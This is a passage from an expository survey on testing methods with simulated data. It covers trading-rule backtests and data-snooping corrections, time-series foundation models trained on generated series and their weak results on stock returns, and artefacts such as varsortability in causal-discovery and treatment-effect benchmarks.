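*Forecasting trends with asset prices* shows that when the filter's estimate is positive, the hidden trend is more likely than not to be positive, even if the trader has the reversion speed and trend volatility badly wrong. This might justify following the sign of the estimate and ignoring its size, as the moving-average crossing does. But the theorem assumes that prices have a hidden trend, so it can't help a trader who doubts that there is one.

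### The two rules on real prices

Bel Hadj Ayed and colleagues also tested their two rules, the one-year filter and the crossing of a 5-day and a 252-day average, on real prices. They used nine stock indices, including the S&P 500, the DAX and the Nikkei 225, and nine exchange rates against the euro, from December 1999 to February 2015. The tests allowed daily trades at the closing price and assumed no trading costs. The crossing rule had the higher Sharpe ratio in 17 of the 18 cases, all except the euro against the Brazilian real, even though the filter's volatility setting was based on data from the whole period, which would not have been available at the time of each trade.

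This agrees with the simulations, in which the crossing rule did better when the trend was weak, but the reason may be different. The filter's main fault in the simulations was taking oversized positions, which does not affect the Sharpe ratio. On the market data, the filter more likely did worse because it used one volatility figure for all 15 years. It would then have taken its largest positions after the largest price moves, when markets were most turbulent.

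The comparison also doesn't show whether either rule was worth using, because a rule can beat one that loses money without being profitable itself. Over 15 years, a measured Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.26, as large as the whole edge from $\phi=0.02$. Comparing two rules on the same prices cancels some of this noise, but the 18 cases are far from independent because stock indices tend to rise and fall together and all the exchange rates share the euro.

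Including trading costs would probably widen the crossing rule's lead, because the filter's position changes every day and the crossing rule's changes only when the averages cross. It would also lower both results, possibly below zero. The results also depend on the period tested, which includes the long stock market falls of 2000–2002 and 2007–2009. Long falls suit a slow rule that can sell short, but a period of short falls and quick recoveries would suit it much less.

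### Simulated prices without the trend

A researcher can also leave the supposed signal out of the generator, making it a null model, and use the simulated prices to find out how much a rule would earn by luck. If the rule earns much more on the real prices than on almost all of the simulated ones, the real prices contain something that the null model lacks.

Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron (1991) used this method in a Santa Fe Institute working paper to test 26 versions of two popular kinds of trading rule on the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1897 to 1986. One kind compares a short moving average with a long one, and the other buys or sells when the price leaves its recent range. They fitted a null model to the real returns and kept the residuals, the parts of the returns that the model does not explain. They created many artificial histories of the index by drawing residuals at random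 and feeding them back through the model. They then ran the rules on each history and compared the profits with those on the real one.

They did this with three null models. The first was a random walk, in which each return is independent of past returns. The second was the one-day generator with $\phi$ fitted to the Dow. In the third, called GARCH-M, volatility changes over time and expected returns change with it. The published version, *Simple Technical Trading Rules and the Stochastic Properties of Stock Returns* (1992), added a fourth, in which price falls raise volatility more than price rises do. None of the four could account for the rules' results on the real index. Returns there were negative on average after sell signals. They were higher and less volatile after buy signals, so the higher returns were not simply a reward for taking more risk.

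Brock and colleagues used the one-day generator to test how much of the rules' profit one day's memory could explain, and found that it could not explain enough. This is much stronger evidence than a profit on matched data because the result could have gone the other way. Still, rejecting a null model shows only that the model is missing something, which may not be a trend that anyone could trade on.

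An even simpler null model shuffles the order of the real returns, which keeps every return but destroys any pattern over time. Levich and Thomas did this thousands of times in a study of exchange rates. Simple trading rules very often earned far more on the real series than on the shuffled ones. When Levich and Thomas split their 15 years of data into three equal periods, some rules earned less in the last, from 1986 to 1990, though their profits were still positive on average.

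### Thousands of forgotten rules

The null models do not correct for how the 26 rules were chosen. Traders had been trying out rules on the Dow for most of a century, and the ones that reached the textbooks were those that had worked. A researcher who tests only these rules on the same index is testing the few that did well there out of a very large number tried. Economists call this data-snooping. It is the overfitting by repeated trials described in the first section, but with the trials spread across a whole profession.

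Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1998), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, ran 7,846 trading rules, of the kinds that traders had used, on Dow data from 1897 to 1996. To see how well the best of so many rules could do by luck, they built 500 artificial histories by joining blocks of consecutive days drawn at random from the real history. The blocks averaged ten days. In each artificial history, they measured how far each rule's average return rose above its own average on the real data, and kept the largest rise. Because each rule is compared with itself, the largest rise reflects only luck. The corrected p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the largest rise exceeded the best rule's average return on the real data.

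The old results held up after the correction. The best rule over the full century compared the price with its five-day average. It earned 17.2% a year, compared with 4.3% for holding the index, ignoring dividends. The corrected p-value was below 0.002 for the full century and for each of the four subperiods up to 1986. A trader without hindsight could have made 14.9% a year before costs by following, each day, whichever rule had earned the most so far.

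Costs and timing weaken this result considerably. The five-day rule traded about 63 times a year, so a cost of 0.27% per trade would have taken all its profit, and Sullivan and colleagues think costs were probably higher than that early in the century. They also tested trading one day after the signal. Some shares in an index have not traded for hours, and when their old prices catch up the next day, the index appears to follow a trend that a trader could not have used. With the delay, the best return fell to 7.8% a year. This was still significant, but the best Sharpe ratio fell from 0.82 to 0.34, with a corrected p-value of 0.26.

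The five-day rule, chosen on data up to 1986, earned only 2.8% a year over the next ten years, which chance could easily explain. Sullivan and colleagues also tested all 7,846 rules on S&P 500 futures from 1984 to 1996. Futures are contracts to buy or sell at a later date, and they are cheap to trade and easy to sell short. The best rule earned almost 10% a year. Its p-value was 0.04 when tested by itself, which many researchers would report as a discovery, but 0.90 after correction for the other rules.

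Sullivan and colleagues consider whether this later period was just unlucky, but they regard its 3,291 trading days as enough to judge the rules reasonably precisely. That is right for a large edge. If a rule had kept a Sharpe ratio of 0.82, its average return over ten more years would have been at least two standard errors above zero about three times in four. But for $\phi=0.02$, the trader would need three times as many days to have an even chance of detecting the trend. The later data are therefore good evidence that the large profits had gone, but they don't settle whether a small trend remained. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that cheaper trading and more active markets may have removed the old patterns, which would be an example of a changing regime.

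Work on individual shares is more favourable to technical analysis. Lo, Mamaysky and Wang (2000), in *Foundations of Technical Analysis*, wrote a program to find the shapes that analysts look for in charts, such as a "head and shoulders", a high peak between two lower ones. The program smooths the prices and then searches for particular sequences of highs and lows. On several hundred US stocks from 1962 to 1996, returns after several of the shapes had a different distribution from returns in general. That doesn't necessarily make the shapes profitable to trade on, since the returns may differ only in how widely they vary. Professional analysts who looked at the results thought the standard statistical method smoothed the prices too much, so Lo and colleagues cut the smoothing window to 30% of its recommended width.

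### Can people tell real charts from random ones?

Analysts in two studies could not reliably pick out real price charts from random ones, which they should be able to do if, as many technical analysts believe, the eye can find patterns that statistical tests miss. In *Can Analysts Distinguish between Real and Randomly Generated Stock Prices?*, Arditti and McCollough (1978) gave investment analysts three charts for each of five well-known stocks, one showing the real prices and two showing random series with matching statistics. The analysts showed no consistent ability to find the real one. In *The Technical Analysis Challenge*, Burns (2003) repeated the exercise and found almost no sign of skill, although many of the analysts were very sure of their answers.

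A later experiment had the opposite result. For *Is It Real, or Is It Randomized?*, Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2010) built an online game that showed two moving price charts, one real and one made by shuffling the real returns. Players clicked on the chart they thought was real and learned at once whether they were right. The 78 players made 8,015 guesses on eight sets of data and beat chance on all eight. People who worked in finance were right 73.6% of the time, and everyone else 72.2%.

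Hasanhodzic and colleagues attribute the players' success to the immediate feedback. One player reported being unable to tell the two charts apart at first, but after some practice the real one often stood out in under a second. The real chart was the smoother one in some games and the rougher one in others, so a player without feedback would not have known which to choose. The analysts in the 1978 study may have lacked only this information.

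The direct evidence of learning is mixed, however. A follow-up study, *What do humans perceive in asset returns?* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2014), compared the first fifth of new players' guesses with the last fifth. In the shuffling game, accuracy rose on seven of the eight data sets, for example from 51% to 59% on corn prices, but fell from 79% to 59% on corporate bonds. The players had to practise before the game began, so the comparison may miss some of their learning.

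The follow-up also included a harder game, in which the false chart came from the one-day generator, with $\phi$ fitted to the real returns. The players still clearly beat chance on five of the eight sets, which were the daily bond index and the four sets with prices a minute or less apart. On daily prices for corn, the Canadian dollar and the Dow, there was little or no evidence that they did. The contrast with the 1978 study may therefore come partly from the data, since very short-term prices have features that daily prices lack.

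The players may also have noticed something useless for trading. In real markets, calm days and turbulent days come in runs, and shuffling breaks these up. A player who notices the runs can pick out the real chart without knowing whether the next move will be up or down. The harder game doesn't rule this out, because its generator has constant volatility. Its noise is also normally distributed, so an occasional very large move would reveal the real chart. Burns (2010), in *Some Hypotheses about ARORA, the Financial Turing Test*, had proposed a generator with heavier tails and a changing $\phi$, and expected players to fail against it. He also objected that recognising a real series is different from predicting its next move.

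If the eye can find tradable patterns, people should therefore be able to pick out the real chart, but picking it out doesn't prove that the patterns are tradable. Failing to pick it out is evidence against the eye, though some trading rules could still work. The longest charts in the game had 500 prices, so an estimate of $\phi$ from one of them has a standard error of about 0.045. Neither a person nor a computer could reliably detect a real trend of 0.02 in a single chart.

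## Forecasting models tested on generated time series

Traders wrote by hand the assumptions behind the rules in the last two sections. A neural forecasting model learns its assumptions from the series it trains on, and many of those series are now synthetic.

A time-series foundation model is a neural network that trains once on a large collection of series and then forecasts new ones without further training (zero-shot forecasting). Two well-known examples, Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, train on a mix of real and generated series. According to *SynForecast* (2026), a software library for generating series, several other models train on generated series alone.

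### How the series are made

*Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) describes KernelSynth, a time series generator that uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole curves. A function called the kernel sets the covariance between a curve's values at any two times. KernelSynth's bank of simple kernels includes a linear one for trends, a periodic one for cycles, one for smooth drift, and one for plain noise. For each series, the program draws up to five kernels at random, randomly adds or multiplies them together, and samples one curve from the Gaussian process with the combined kernel.

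Two kernels are enough to show what this does. The linear kernel $tt'$ produces straight lines with random slopes. Let $p(t,t')$ be a periodic kernel with a period of seven days. Adding and multiplying them gives

$$tt'+p(t,t')\;\rightarrow\;a\,t+c(t),\qquad tt'\times p(t,t')\;\rightarrow\;t\,c(t)$$

where $a$ is a random slope and $c(t)$ is a random weekly cycle. The sum is a weekly cycle on top of a steady trend. The product is a weekly cycle whose swings grow over time, as a shop's Saturday peak might while the business expands.

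These series contain no measurements, but some of their periods come from the calendar. *Reverso* (2026) describes a small forecasting model that trains partly on such series. Their periods include 24 and 168 (the hours in a day and a week), 7, 30 and 365 (the days in a week, a month and a year), and 12 and 52 (the months and weeks in a year).

The family also excludes sudden shifts in level, isolated spikes, and random runs of calm and turbulent days, because all the values of a curve are jointly normal once the program has picked the kernels. With time running from 0 to 1, no kernel in the bank is ever negative, and neither are their sums and products, so two values of a series never have a negative covariance. This rules out day-to-day reversals, including the one-day generator with a negative $\phi$.

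### Tests on generated patterns

A network trained long enough on series from one generator approximates the best procedure for that generator, the one in the first section's theorem. Testing it on more series from the same generator mainly checks that the training worked.

Ansari and colleagues tested a 200-million-parameter Chronos model on generated series. It accurately forecast linear trends, cycles with up to three periods, and sums and products of trends and cycles. Success was likely because about a tenth of the model's training series came from KernelSynth, a generator that produces these same kinds of patterns.

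The autoregressive tests are more informative, because the KernelSynth bank has no kernel for these processes. Each value depended on the previous one to four values, plus noise. With one or two lags, a classical model fitted to the series had smaller errors than Chronos. With three or four, Chronos did about as well as a fitted model with the correct number of lags, and better than AutoARIMA, a standard program that has to choose the number of lags itself. However, Chronos may have learned to forecast such series from real data, which made up the other nine tenths of its training data.

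Chronos's failures on generated series exposed real defects in the model. It forecast exponential growth poorly, and Ansari and colleagues suspect that its training data contained too few examples. It also cannot predict the full height of rare spikes, because it divides each series by its mean absolute value and can only output numbers up to 15 times that mean. If a series is zero except for a spike of height 1 every 20 steps, the mean is 1/20 and the highest possible forecast is 15/20. The same limit would apply to any real series of this shape, such as orders for a rarely needed spare part.

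Researchers have tested language models in a similar way, using written exams. Cai, Choudhry and colleagues (2024), in *TimeSeriesExam*, used 104 templates to generate over 700 multiple-choice questions about patterns, noise, anomalies, similarity and causality. One question asks whether a series is likely to be a random walk. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026) explains that each answer option has its own generator, so the program picks the correct answer first and then generates a series to fit it. Of the seven language models that Cai and colleagues tested, closed ones such as GPT-4 did much better than open ones on simple concepts, and all seven struggled with causality.

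Scores on a corrected version with 746 questions are now fairly high. *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (2026) reports 78.6% for its own model and 78.0% for GPT-oss-120B, an open language model that could run Python code on the series. The gap is about four questions, which could easily be due to chance.

A good score shows that a model can recognise textbook types of series. Whether a test series is a random walk is known only because the test's creators generated it. For a real exchange rate, even several decades of prices may not be enough to tell. Question wording can also inflate scores. In *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series* (2024), GPT-4 did well on questions written by two smaller language models even when it received no series, so the wording must have revealed some answers. According to *TS-Agent* (2025), that study's benchmark has one part with generated series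 and three with real ones, so readers can at least compare the two.

### Real series after synthetic training

Forecasting real series is a much better test, and models trained only on generated series now do well at it. Two widely used public benchmarks are GIFT-Eval, which has 97 forecasting tasks, and fev-bench, which has 100, from fields such as energy, retail, health care and economics. GIFT-Eval's main score is the error of the model's whole range of forecasts, measured against the outcome and divided by the error of a "seasonal naive" forecast, which repeats the value from one cycle earlier. A score below 1 means the model did better than the seasonal naive forecast.

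In 2024, Ansari and colleagues got their most consistent gains when they used generated series as a supplement, with KernelSynth data making up about 10% of the training data. A model trained only on KernelSynth data did worse than one trained with real data, but it still beat several established methods.

Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, closed much of this gap with a new generator, SarSim0. Its base series follow a classical model, SARIMA, in which each value depends on recent values, values one season earlier, and noise. SarSim0 then combines a fast cycle with a slower one and adds bursts of noise. Oreshkin and colleagues trained the same network, PatchTST, on data from each of three generators. They tested it on GIFT-Eval and on the M-Series, which contains over 100,000 series from older forecasting competitions. The M-Series errors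 are on a different scale, but lower is better in both columns.

| Method and training data | GIFT-Eval error | M-Series error |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, ForecastPFN generator | 1.060 | 0.105 |
| PatchTST, KernelSynth | 0.702 | 0.119 |
| PatchTST, SarSim0 | 0.573 | 0.097 |
| PatchTST, each dataset's own past | 0.587 | 0.090 |
| AutoARIMA, fitted to each series | 0.912 | 0.096 |

On GIFT-Eval, the network trained on SarSim0 slightly beat the same network trained on each dataset's own past. It also beat the versions of Chronos trained on real data, the best of which scored 0.647. The same network did worse than the seasonal naive forecast when trained on series from the ForecastPFN generator. ForecastPFN and KernelSynth rank in opposite orders on the two benchmarks, so no single ranking of the generators holds on both. Part of SarSim0's lead over KernelSynth may come from a larger number of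 training series, because KernelSynth is slow and Oreshkin and colleagues could store only 10 million of its series, compared with about a billion from SarSim0.

*TempoPFN* (Moroshan, Siems and colleagues, 2025) combined ten generators, including ones for spikes, for sudden steps, and for series that return to a changing average level and switch between regimes. The model scored 0.533 on GIFT-Eval, seventh overall, and came fifth of 14 on fev-bench, ahead of some models trained on real data. Replacing its network with a very different one changed the error by only 0.7%, while removing a single generator raised it by 2.4% to 26%. *Mix, Don't Pick* (2026) likewise found that the choice of synthetic training series strongly affected GIFT-Eval scores for two different networks.

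The model's strengths and weaknesses reflect the kinds of series its generators produce. It did well on bursty data, such as computer workloads and Covid deaths, and badly on series with several overlapping cycles. On long forecasts of electricity use recorded every 15 minutes, its error was 1.010, compared with 0.656 for TiRex, a rival model trained on real series, some of them from GIFT-Eval. Moroshan and colleagues used GIFT-Eval itself to measure how much each generator helped, so choosing generators by those measurements would mean fitting the model to the benchmark. The fev-bench result is less open to this objection.

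Chronos-2, the leader on fev-bench in that comparison, provides separate evidence that a model can learn to use relations between series from synthetic examples and then apply this to real ones. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, trained it on both real and generated single series, but all its groups of related series were synthetic. One part of the network uses related series, such as promotions and sales, to improve a forecast. Switching that part on cut the model's errors on fev-bench by a further 4.1 percentage points, measured relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

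### The same kind of model on stock returns

Daily stock returns are much harder to forecast. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Franklin, 2026) compared six pretrained models with five networks trained on the stocks themselves. The models forecast the next 20 trading days of returns for five large US companies from the previous 512. The pretrained models won eight of the ten comparisons, but the simplest baseline, a forecast of zero every day, was almost as good. A model beat that baseline by a statistically significant margin in only two pairings of model and stock. Tests at the 5% level would produce one or two such results by chance even if none of the six models had any skill on any of the five stocks.

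The wrong baseline can also make a useless forecast look good. In *When Directional Accuracy Lies* (2026), a version of TimesFM adapted to stock data predicted the direction of NASDAQ shares correctly 63% of the time at the longest horizon. Always predicting a rise would have been right 71% of the time. Without the adaptation, TimesFM did worse than this baseline at every horizon.

The largest study, *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025), covers 23 years of US stocks. It forecasts each stock's next-day return from its last 5, 21, 252 or 512 daily returns. The main baseline is CatBoost, a standard machine-learning method based on decision trees, retrained every year on past returns. The study measures accuracy by $R^2$, the percentage reduction in squared error compared with forecasting zero. Ignoring trading costs, it also simulates a portfolio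 that each day buys the 10% of stocks with the highest forecasts and sells short the 10% with the lowest.

| Model | $R^2$, 5 days of history | $R^2$, 512 days | Sharpe ratio, 5 days | Sharpe ratio, 512 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.25% | −0.03% | 5.70 | 6.39 |
| Chronos, zero-shot | −46.86% | −1.37% | −3.99 | 2.92 |
| TimesFM 2, zero-shot | −27.96% | −2.80% | −4.16 | −0.18 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned on returns | −17.02% | −1.89% | −0.80 | −0.32 |
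| Chronos, trained from scratch on returns | −3.18% | −0.59% | −0.07 | 5.42 |

The public versions of Chronos and TimesFM may have been trained on data from the test years. That would have given them an advantage, which makes their poor results stronger evidence that they forecast badly.

Most of the difference from the public benchmarks comes from the data. Electricity use, traffic and sales repeat every day, week or year. Ansari and colleagues noted that the seasonal naive forecast was competitive with standard statistical methods on 15 datasets, mostly from fields like energy and transport. If a daily cycle accounts for 90% of the variance in electricity use, the signal-to-noise ratio is 9. For daily stock returns, Noguer i Alonso and Franklin say that the predictable share of the variance is typically under 1%, which gives a ratio below about 0.01.

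A model that expects strong patterns will make forecasts that are far too large for such data. Suppose that a forecast $f$ is unrelated to the actual return $r$. Then

$$R^2=1-\frac{E[(r-f)^2]}{E[r^2]}=-\frac{E[f^2]}{E[r^2]}$$

By this formula, an $R^2$ of −46.86% means that the forecasts were typically about two thirds as large as the returns. If only 1% of the variance is predictable, ideal forecasts are a tenth as large as the returns. From five days of history, Chronos extrapolated patterns that were almost entirely noise, much like the Kalman filter set for strong trends in the section on trading rules. A longer history contained more evidence that the apparent patterns did not last.

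The losses on short histories had a second cause. Forecasts with no information would give a Sharpe ratio near zero before costs, not −3.99. Rahimikia and colleagues note that the rankings were informative but inverted, as they would be if the models extended recent price moves while daily returns tended to reverse. Synthetic series from KernelSynth, which lack such reversals, may have contributed, but the study cannot separate their effect from that of the real training series.

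A much smaller Chronos, trained from scratch on US returns, came close to CatBoost with 512 days of history, so the network design was not the main obstacle. Fine-tuning the public models on the same returns helped much less, and none of the fine-tuned versions had a Sharpe ratio above 0.07. Among the zero-shot models, Toto, from the software company Datadog, was an exception. It reached a Sharpe ratio of 6.10 with 512 days of history, even though its $R^2$ was −110.78%. It got the sizes of the returns badly wrong but ranked the stocks well, and the portfolio depends only on the ranking.

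Generated series were still useful as a supplement to real training data. Rahimikia and colleagues trained a small TimesFM from scratch on returns from 94 countries and regions, and it achieved a Sharpe ratio of 3.30 with 512 days of history. Adding KernelSynth-style series raised the ratio to 7.07, close to the 7.62 achieved by adding the same quantity of real company data. The synthetic series had no financial content, so the gain probably came from having more, and more varied, training data. Their usefulness in training does not make them a good test of a model for returns.

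A real investor could not have achieved any of these Sharpe ratios. CatBoost's ratio came almost entirely from the smallest companies, whose shares are expensive to trade. With 512 days of history, it was 12.69 for the smallest quarter of companies and 0.16 for the largest. A charge of 0.2% a day on all positions cut CatBoost's overall ratio from 6.39 to −0.47. The best ratio in the same cost comparison was 0.06, from the TimesFM model with added synthetic series.

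## Causal discovery algorithms on simulated graphs

Researchers in causal discovery try to work out from data which variables influence which. They test their algorithms mainly on simulated data, because nobody knows the right answer for most real systems.

A causal discovery algorithm usually outputs a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. In the graph rain → wet road → accidents, rain causes accidents only by making the road wet. Observational data often fit several graphs. Here rain and accidents are correlated, but among days with equally wet roads they are unrelated. The reversed graph, accidents → wet road → rain, would produce the same pattern. All graphs that share such a pattern form a *Markov equivalence class*, and without further assumptions an algorithm can find only the class.

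In the usual simulation, a program draws a random graph, gives each arrow a random weight, and computes each variable as the weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) used typical settings: 10 to 50 variables, 1,000 samples, positive or negative weights between 0.5 and 2 in size, and noise with a standard deviation between 0.5 and 2. The tester gives the algorithm the data without the graph, then counts the mistakes in the arrows the algorithm returns.

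Two newer algorithms, NOTEARS (2018) and GOLEM (2020), did very well in such tests. Both gradually adjust all the arrow weights together until the graph fits the data. NOTEARS often came close to the exact graph, even where its theory guaranteed only the equivalence class.

### A clue in the variances

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald found that the simulations give away much of the answer by accident. Take a chain of three variables, A → B → C, with every weight equal to 1 and independent noise of variance 1 in each variable:

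$$A=N_A,\qquad B=A+N_B,\qquad C=B+N_C$$

Each variable contains its own noise plus the noise of every variable before it. The variances of independent terms add, so A has variance 1, B has 2 and C has 3. Sorting the variables by variance therefore recovers the causal order, and regressing each variable on those before it gives the arrows. For C, the regression gives B a weight of 1 and A a weight of 0, so there is an arrow from B to C but none from A to C.

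Random weights weaken this pattern only slightly. A weight of 0.5 passes on a quarter of the cause's variance, so an effect can have less variance than its cause. But two thirds of the weights in the usual simulation have an absolute value above 1, and these pass on more variance than the cause has, unless another path cancels part of it.

Reisach and colleagues define *varsortability* as the share of directed paths in a graph that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 means sorting does no better than chance. The chain above has three paths (A to B, B to C, and A to C through B), and variance rises along all of them, so its varsortability is 1. In the simulations with typical settings, varsortability averaged above 0.94.

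They then built a deliberately trivial baseline that sorts the variables by variance and runs the regressions. On random graphs with 50 variables, it did as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM. Sorting by variance also helped when the effects were non-linear. On one set of sparse graphs, it led to an average of 7.7 wrong conclusions about how intervening on one variable would affect another, compared with 27.9 for a random order. On a denser set, the averages were 7.6 and 59.5.

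NOTEARS contains no sorting step, but it looks for the graph with the smallest squared error, which has a similar effect. A variable without causes contributes its whole variance to this error, and any other variable contributes only what its causes leave unexplained. If $r$ is the correlation between A and B, then

$$\text{error}(A\to B)-\text{error}(B\to A)=r^2\,\big[\operatorname{Var}(A)-\operatorname{Var}(B)\big]$$

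so the arrow from the lower variance to the higher one always has the smaller error. In the chain, A → B has an error of 2 and B → A an error of 2.5, and the correct arrow wins. Now suppose that someone records A in millimetres instead of centimetres, which multiplies its values by 10. The errors become 101 and 52, and the wrong arrow wins. The usual simulation is therefore a matched generator for NOTEARS, probably without anyone having intended it.

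### Before and after rescaling

Dividing each variable by its standard deviation gives every variable a variance of 1 and removes the clue. NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise in every variable had performed excellently, but they did far worse when Reisach and colleagues rescaled the data this way. The version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise improved, but no version of either algorithm could recover the graph or even its equivalence class. The sorting baseline fell to the level of a random order. Older algorithms that rely on correlations or tests of independence don't use the scale of the data, so rescaling should not affect them.

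*Composable Causality* (2026), a study of time series, confirms this. It reports an average varsortability of 0.93 on its raw benchmark for the links between variables at the same moment. The sorting baseline had an F1 score (which is lowered by both missing and false arrows, and is 1 for a perfect graph) of 0.93, compared with 0.99 for DYNOTEARS, a time-series version of NOTEARS. The variance clue had no effect on three scale-invariant methods. For other methods, its effect was largest on seasonal series, where it accounted for a difference between 0.79 and 0.46.

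In real data, the variables' variances may reveal much less about their causal order. Reisach and colleagues found a varsortability of 0.57 in a well-known set of protein measurements, and the algorithms that performed best on simulated data had no consistent advantage there.

Rescaling also leaves a second clue to the direction of the arrows, because it doesn't change the correlations between variables. In the chain with unit weights, the correlation between A and B is $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71, and between B and C $\sqrt{2/3}$, or 0.82. A fourth variable would have a correlation of 0.87 with C. The correlations grow because each variable receives more variance from its parent than the last one did, while the variance of the fresh noise stays the same. A rule that points the arrows in the direction of growing correlations is therefore right more often than chance.

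*A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) extends this idea to whole graphs by sorting the variables by increasing $R^2$, the fraction of each variable's variance that all the others can explain. The method works equally well on raw and rescaled data, but the resulting order can be wrong. In the three-variable chain, the fractions are 1/2 for A, 3/4 for B and 2/3 for C, so sorting puts A first but swaps B and C. B is easier to predict than C because it has a neighbour on both sides.

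### What the newer benchmarks removed

Several groups have since designed generators without these clues. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues, 2024) rescales each variable before using it to compute any others. In the chain, B then has a variance of 1 when C is computed from it, so the correlation between B and C is 0.71 again and no longer reveals the direction.

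Such repairs can reverse a clue instead of removing it. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) found that one earlier attempt produced data in which variance and $R^2$ tended to fall along the causal order. Another removed the variance clue but left an $R^2$ clue as strong as the original, pointing the other way. An algorithm can exploit a reversed clue just as easily by sorting the variables in the opposite order.

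By 2026, the generators built to remove the variance clue no longer produced it, but ordinary simulations still did, as the time-series study shows. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods of generating data, including simple rescaling and the method of Ormaniec and colleagues. All four kept varsortability at about 0.5, but the shape of the random graphs still revealed much of the causal order.

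This clue depends on what they call relatives. Two variables are relatives if they have a common ancestor, counting each variable as an ancestor of itself. Suppose rain and a burst pipe can each make a road wet. Rain has two relatives, itself and the wet road, and so does the burst pipe. The wet road has three. The number of relatives never falls from cause to effect, because a variable's ancestors include all the ancestors of its causes. An algorithm can estimate a variable's number of relatives by counting the variables correlated with it.

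In a chain, the count is useless because every variable is a relative of every other. In random graphs with about one to five arrows per variable, a range that covers many published simulations, the count usually rises from cause to effect. Sorting variables by this count did almost as well as FLOP, a leading algorithm, on some of the most common settings. The 2026 paper also measured how strong this clue is in graphs for real systems, on the same scale as varsortability. The values ranged from 0.50 for a network of 11 proteins to 0.96 for a production line with 98 variables. A benchmark where the clue is always strong may therefore be misleading for protein networks, although it may be realistic for production lines.

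Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, doubt that any benchmark can be neutral. They compared FLOP with DirectLiNGAM, an algorithm that can find the exact graph if the noise is not normally distributed. FLOP finds only the equivalence class, so in this comparison they picked one graph from the class at random. The simulated noise met DirectLiNGAM's requirement, but FLOP still did better on random graphs with 50 variables, whose equivalence classes were so small that picking at random lost little accuracy. On simple chains of 50 variables, each class contained 50 graphs, and DirectLiNGAM did better. Testers who used only one of these kinds of graph would have seen a clear winner, with no sign that the result depended on the kind of graph.

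They also argue that rescaling each variable during generation removes one artefact but introduces another. It restricts the weights to a narrower range, where some real links produce only faint correlations. This puts algorithms that depend on detecting those correlations at a disadvantage.

Kugler and colleagues question why researchers treat sortability as an artefact. They suggest it might be a real property of some systems and cite a 2025 study by Lohse and Wahl that gives evidence for this. However, *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (2026) reports low sortability by both variance and $R^2$ on its real-world graphs. An engineer who measures the same error in the same units at each stage of a production line might reasonably expect it to accumulate, so that variance increases from one stage to the next. For variables in unrelated units,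 such as income and blood pressure, the order of the variances has no such meaning, and an algorithm that depends on it needs a separate justification.

### Estimating the effect of a treatment

Benchmarks have a similar influence in a neighbouring field, which estimates how much a known treatment helps different people. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment, so the true individual effect is unknown. Researchers therefore usually use semi-synthetic datasets, which combine data from real people with simulated outcomes.

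The most popular example is IHDP, named after the Infant Health and Development Program, a trial of specialist child care for premature babies. It has 25 real characteristics for 747 infants. For each infant, a weighted sum $s$ of these characteristics determines the expected outcome without treatment, $\mu_0$, and with it, $\mu_1$:

$$\mu_0=e^{\,s+c},\qquad \mu_1=s-\omega$$

where $c$ and $\omega$ are constants. On 1,000 simulated versions of this dataset, a neural network called TARNet had an average error of 0.88, compared with 3.8 for a causal forest, a method based on decision trees that economists often use.

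Curth, Svensson and colleagues (2021), in *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, asked why TARNet and causal forests performed so differently on IHDP. TARNet estimates the two outcomes and subtracts one from the other, while a causal forest estimates the treatment effect directly. The direct approach should do better when the effect is simpler than the outcomes. In IHDP the effect is $s-\omega-e^{\,s+c}$, which is no simpler than the outcomes. Trees also predict by averaging similar cases, so they do badly at the far end of a steep exponential curve, where there are few cases to average.

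To test this explanation, they added $\mu_0$ to the outcome with treatment, which made the effect a straight line, $(\mu_0+\mu_1)-\mu_0=s-\omega$. The infants and their characteristics stayed the same, but the causal forest now did best throughout, and neural networks no longer had a clear advantage. The ranking of methods did not carry over between two versions of one benchmark, so there is little reason to expect it to carry over from either version to a real trial. Many other simulations in the field build the treated outcome by adding a simple effect to the untreated one, which favours direct methods instead.

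The way researchers averaged the errors added to TARNet's lead. The spread of treatment effects among the infants varied from 0.04 to 51.51 across 100 versions of IHDP, so a few extreme versions dominated the average. In versions with a small spread, the forest methods did better than the neural networks. The extreme versions were also the least plausible, since the treatment severely harmed some infants in them, which does not fit the original trial's results.

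### The dispute over synthetic experiments

Gentzel and colleagues, whose survey of 91 evaluations appeared in the first section, want researchers to rely much less on simulation. They object that researchers tend to match test data to their own assumptions, and that a simulation can contain only influences its designer already knows about, while a real system has others. Adding hidden variables doesn't solve this, because the designer still has to decide what those variables do.

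According to the survey, real data alone are not enough either. Of the 91 papers it covered, 61 used some real data, but 16 of those just inspected the results by eye. Only six papers used real data to check predictions about interventions, which are what most users want from a causal model.

They propose several sources for such checks, including gene-deletion experiments, randomized trials and complex simulators that other people built for other purposes. In their own software experiments, they ran the same queries on a Postgres database under different settings and recorded the results, such as running time, for every combination. They then hid the results for all but one setting per query, choosing which setting to keep based on the query, as an administrator might. They gave the algorithms only these partial records and used the full records to check the predictions.

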